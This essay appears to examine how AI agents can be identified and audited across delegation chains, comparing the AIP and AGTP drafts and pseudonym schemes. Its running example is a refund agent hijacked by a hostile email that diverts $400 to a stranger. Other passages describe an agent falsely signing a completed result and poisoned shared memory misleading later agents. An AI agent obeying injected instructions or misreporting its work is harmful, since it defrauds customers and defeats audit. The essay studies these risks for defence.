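Prakash measured the protocol on one Apple laptop chip:

| What he measured | Result |
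|---|---|
| Checking a simple token with no delegation (356 bytes) | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a chain with five delegations (2.2 to 2.4 KB) | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Time added to a tool call of 0.3 ms | 0.22 ms for a simple token, 0.18 ms for a chain |
| Time added when one agent delegates to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

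The last result comes from only ten runs, and all the traffic stayed on one machine. But the language model took more than a thousand times as long as the protocol, so even a much slower network check would barely delay a job.

Prakash's security test is less informative. It consisted of six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while an ordinary signed token rejected 400. The ordinary token missed chains that were too long and delegations without a reason. It was bound to miss these, because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. The test also didn't include the use of a stolen token before it expires. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent this, and he leaves it to protections such as nonces.

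The spending limit is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to each token separately and the airline doesn't add up what an agent has already spent. The coordinator could give each of the four sub-agents a $500 limit, because no single limit would exceed its own. Together they could spend $2,000, and every token would pass the check. Prakash leaves enforcing a total to the software that runs the agents.

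The final block is only the agent's own account of its work. A hijacked refund agent could sign "completed" along with a hash of a false result. Prakash lets the coordinator or an outside party check the result and add a signature, but doesn't require it. The stated reason is also a weak safeguard, since an agent can write any non-empty text in that field.

### AGTP: task names on top of a lasting name

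*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) arranges identifiers in layers, keeping the fixed name and adding temporary ones below it. It is part of a proposed protocol for traffic between agents. Version 02, dated 1 June 2026, is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF and expires on 3 December.

| Layer | Identifiers | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Agent-ID, Owner-ID | The agent, and the person or organisation accountable for it |
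| Context | Session-ID, Task-ID | A series of exchanges between parties, or a job that takes several requests |
| Interaction | Request-ID, Response-ID, Action-ID | One request, the answer to it, and the action taken |
| Governance | Evaluation-ID, Decision-ID | The policy check before an action, and its verdict |
| Audit | Audit-ID | The signed record that contains the others |

The Agent-ID is a hash of a signed founding document that names the owner. An agent keeps the same Agent-ID for its whole life unless it changes owners, in which case it gets a new one. One session can include several tasks, and one task can run over several sessions. The caller creates the Request-ID because, according to Hood's version 01 from May, it couldn't otherwise prove it had issued the request before the server received it.

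Whoever answers a request signs a record that contains these identifiers and the Audit-ID of its own previous record. The Audit-ID of record number *n* is

A(n) = SHA-256(signed record n), where record n contains A(n − 1).

If someone edits an old record, its SHA-256 hash changes and no longer matches the one in the next record. Copying an agent would also leave a trace, because the next records of the original and the copy would contain the same previous Audit-ID, but someone would have to compare the two records to notice.

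If the airline used AGTP, it would sign the record of the $400 refund and keep it in its own chain, where the refund agent couldn't delete it. A record must also cite any records by other agents that it depends on. The refund agent reports to the coordinator only after the airline has answered, so its record can cite the airline's, and the coordinator's final record can cite those of all four sub-agents. An investigator who starts from the coordinator can follow these citations down to all 20 calls. If she starts from the airline, she would have to search by Agent-ID or Task-ID, which Hood makes optional, because no citation leads from the airline's record up to the refund agent.

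The hash chain offers less protection against the operator. The travel company holds its agents' signing keys, so it could rewrite an agent's entire chain and sign it again. Only someone who had kept one of the old Audit-IDs could prove it had done so, because the draft doesn't provide for sending them to a public log.

IETF participants have begun discussing such records. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF's San Francisco meeting included an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT).

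### What the investigator can find out

The travel company could name its five agents in three ways. All five could share the company's one durable ID, which also covers its other customers' jobs. Each could have a task ID that the company signs but doesn't link to the others. Or each could have a task ID with a signed link to its parent, as in AIP. In all three cases the airline knows whose booking the agent changed, because the access token identifies her account.

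| Question | One durable ID | Unlinked task IDs | Task IDs with signed parent links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instance acted? | Only the travel company can say | The airline can tell it apart from the other agents | The airline can tell it apart and knows its place in the job |
| Who authorised it? | Only the travel company can say which agent gave the order | Only the travel company, if it kept a list | The airline can read this in the token |
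| What else did it do? | Each service can list the calls under that name, mixed with other jobs | Each service can find the refund agent's calls | The services can also find the job's other 15 calls |
| What should be revoked? | The name, which stops every customer's job | The refund agent's ID | The refund agent's ID, or the coordinator's and all those below it |

With the durable ID, all ten calls the airline sees for this customer carry the same identifier, so the airline can't use it to pick out the three refund calls. The audit then depends on the travel company's own logs, and the company may not want to find its agent at fault.

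Unlinked task IDs are a clear improvement at the start of the investigation. The airline can isolate the three refund calls, and if it passes the ID to the hotel and the car hire company, each can check the one refund the agent requested there. But if the attacker had hijacked the coordinator instead, blocking the refund agent would achieve little. The coordinator could start another sub-agent with a new ID, and none of the three companies would know that the two sub-agents were connected.

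With signed links, the airline can see that the coordinator gave the refund agent permission to claim up to $400 for a cancelled flight. The three companies can also pool their logs and group all 20 calls, since the four sub-agents' tokens share the same first block. They can then reject every chain that contains the coordinator's identifier. They would have to set up this check themselves, because AIP relies on tokens expiring in under an hour and its software doesn't check for revoked ones.

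None of the three designs would lead the investigator to the email. The refund was within the agent's permissions. The signed links record who gave authority to whom, and the attacker isn't in the chain because he never had authority to delegate. His harmful instruction arrived as data. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and data sources as a separate area of interest. An investigator would need a record of those as well as the delegation chain to explain why the money went to a stranger.

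### Theft, tracking and old records

Per-task credentials reduce the damage from a theft. Stealing the refund agent's credential lets a thief claim refunds on one trip for a few minutes, rather than act for every customer the company serves, as the company's durable credential would allow. The travel company's signing key is still a valuable target.

The gain in privacy depends on what a service already knows about the customer. The airline and the hotel need her real name for the booking, so they can recognise her next month even if her agent's identifier has changed. Changing the identifier protects her privacy much more when the agent compares fares or reads about an illness on sites that don't need to know who she is. Flanagan therefore asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and how identifying them affects the people they act for.

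Parent links can undo this gain in privacy. If the first block contains a permanent coordinator's name, two sites can compare that name and link the customer's jobs, no matter how often the sub-agents' names change. AGTP provides no such privacy, because every request must carry both the Agent-ID and the Owner-ID, and the Owner-ID leads to a document with the owner's legal identity.

Chains also take up space. In Prakash's measurements, a token with one delegation is up to 940 bytes long, so the 20 calls would add about 19 KB to the companies' logs. A plain identifier of 64 characters would add 1.3 KB. For a million such jobs a day, the totals would be 19 GB and 1.3 GB. A large company can easily store 19 GB a day, but a small hotel's booking system might not keep that much data for long. A company could save some of this space by storing only one copy of any block that several tokens share.

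Expired keys cause a more awkward problem, because an auditor may no longer be able to find the public key needed to check an old signature. The agent's private key isn't needed, so the check still works after the agent has destroyed it. For AIP's short-lived sub-agents, the identifier is the public key, so the auditor already has it. But the customer's system or the coordinator may publish its keys in a document that changes. In Prakash's sample document, the key is valid from 1 March to 1 June 2026. An auditor who fetches the document in 2028 may find a different key, so someone has to keep the old version.

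She also needs evidence of when the agent made the signature. Suppose a thief finds the old private key in 2027 and signs a record dated May 2026. The signature verifies, and the date falls within the key's validity period. To expose the forgery, the auditor needs independent evidence, such as a log from a time-stamping service that received hashes of the genuine records in 2026. Her software must also check whether the key was valid at the time of signing. If it checks whether the key is valid today, it will reject even the genuine old records.

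The most serious loss is the agent's history. An agent that does ten jobs a day would use 3,650 task names a year, not counting its sub-agents. If the company doesn't keep a list that connects those names, an auditor can't find out whether the agent has misdirected refunds before. Parent links don't solve this when the cause lies in an earlier job. The refund agent might read the hostile email on Monday and save part of it to a memory that later agents share. On Thursday, a new agent with a new name reads the memory and acts on it. Its parent links lead to Thursday's coordinator and customer but not to Monday's agent.

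More frequent approvals can also make the record of authorisation less meaningful. If the customer had to approve each new identity, she would see at least five requests for a single trip. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. The investigator would then find a valid approval for a request that the customer had never considered. One approval for the whole job, with limits that the sub-agents inherit, would probably be better evidence of what she wanted.

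### New names for old offenders

An operator can exploit a system in which names are free and temporary. Friedman and Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Their paper concerned people on the internet, but it applies well to agents. In their model, players repeatedly meet at random, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. They can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can freely drop a name and return as a newcomer. Players occasionally make mistakes, and some leave for good and new players replace them.

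If everyone treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". Because names are easy to change, honest newcomers are treated badly too. They put up with it because a good reputation is worth more in the long run, while a cheat who changes names has to go through it again. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

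If cheating gains an amount g and starting again under a new name costs c, cheating is profitable whenever g > c. For the stolen refund, g is $400. If the airline limited g by allowing each new name only $50 in refunds, an attacker who can create 100 names would still get $5,000.

Unlinked task IDs are worse than the pseudonyms in Friedman and Resnick's model, where newcomers can keep a name and eventually benefit from its reputation. A task ID ends with the task, so every agent is a newcomer on every job, and accepting distrust at first never earns it better treatment later. A cautious airline would have to treat all agents with suspicion, including those of a customer who has never caused trouble.

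Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but excludes those for whom taking part is worth less than the fee. This would not work for task IDs, because a fee high enough to deter a $400 theft would be charged again for every trip. Signed parent links are more practical, if the chain ends in a lasting name. The airline can then count the theft against the customer or the travel company, whatever the refund agent's name was. However, it can also use the lasting name to track that customer or company.

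### A lasting name that only the issuer knows

A compromise is to hide the lasting name from everyone except an issuer. The travel company registers its agents once. The issuer then signs a new identifier for each task and each service, and each service receives only that identifier and the issuer's name. In the example this takes six identifiers, three for the refund agent and one for each of the other sub-agents, so no two companies receive the same one.

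When the airline discovers the theft, it blocks the identifier it saw and sends it to the issuer. The issuer looks up the lasting name, adds the complaint to that agent's record and can refuse to issue it more identifiers. The compromise works to the extent that an agent can't escape its history by starting a new task, and the airline and the hotel can't track it by comparing names.

But the airline can no longer warn the hotel directly, because the refund agent used a different identifier with the hotel. Only the issuer can work out which other calls the agent made, or which agent gave it the job. Three of the audit's four questions now depend on the issuer, and each party has to trust it for a different reason.

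| Who | What they must trust the issuer to do |
|---|---|
| The customer | Keep the list secret from advertisers, thieves and its own curious staff |
| The airline, hotel and car hire company | Act on complaints, even against agents whose operators pay it |
| The travel company | Not blame its agent for what another agent did |
| The investigator | Keep the list for years, leave it unaltered and hand it over when the law requires |

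The arrangement is weakest when the operator is also the issuer. An investigator would have to ask the company under suspicion for the evidence against it, much as the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. An independent issuer would be better, but if operators pay it, it has a reason to be lenient, as the TRUSTe certificates discussed earlier suggest.

Cryptography can reduce some of this dependence. The issuer could put a commitment into each identifier, computed as

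C = H(L, t, r),

where H is a hash function, L is the agent's lasting name, t is the task identifier and r is a long random number that the issuer keeps secret. The airline can't test guesses at L without knowing r. If an investigator later demands the lasting name, the issuer has to reveal values of L and r that produce the same C. It therefore can't switch the blame to another agent after the theft. It could still have used the wrong name from the start, or claim that it has lost r. Depositing a sealed copy of the list with a court or an auditor would help with the second problem, at the cost of another party that could leak it.

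Friedman and Resnick suggest a way for the customer to keep her privacy without trusting the issuer to protect it. An intermediary checks who she is and signs a single pseudonym, which she can't replace, for one field of activity such as air travel. It uses a blind signature, so it never learns which pseudonym is hers. With RSA signatures, for example, the intermediary has public numbers n and e and a private number s. The customer chooses a pseudonym m and a random number k, which hides m from the intermediary, and sends m·kᵉ. The intermediary raises this to the power s, which gives mˢ·k, and she divides by k to get mˢ, a valid signature on m. All of this arithmetic is modulo n.

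If the customer's agents linked their task IDs to this pseudonym, airlines could remember a theft for as long as they liked, and hotels couldn't connect it to her. But nobody could tell the police who she was, even with a warrant, unless the airline had her name for another reason. A pseudonym she can't replace is also harsh on the victim of an attack. In the example, a hostile email has damaged the only reputation the customer can have with airlines, though she did nothing wrong. Letting her start again would require someone to decide whether she was a victim or an offender, and everyone would have to trust that decision.
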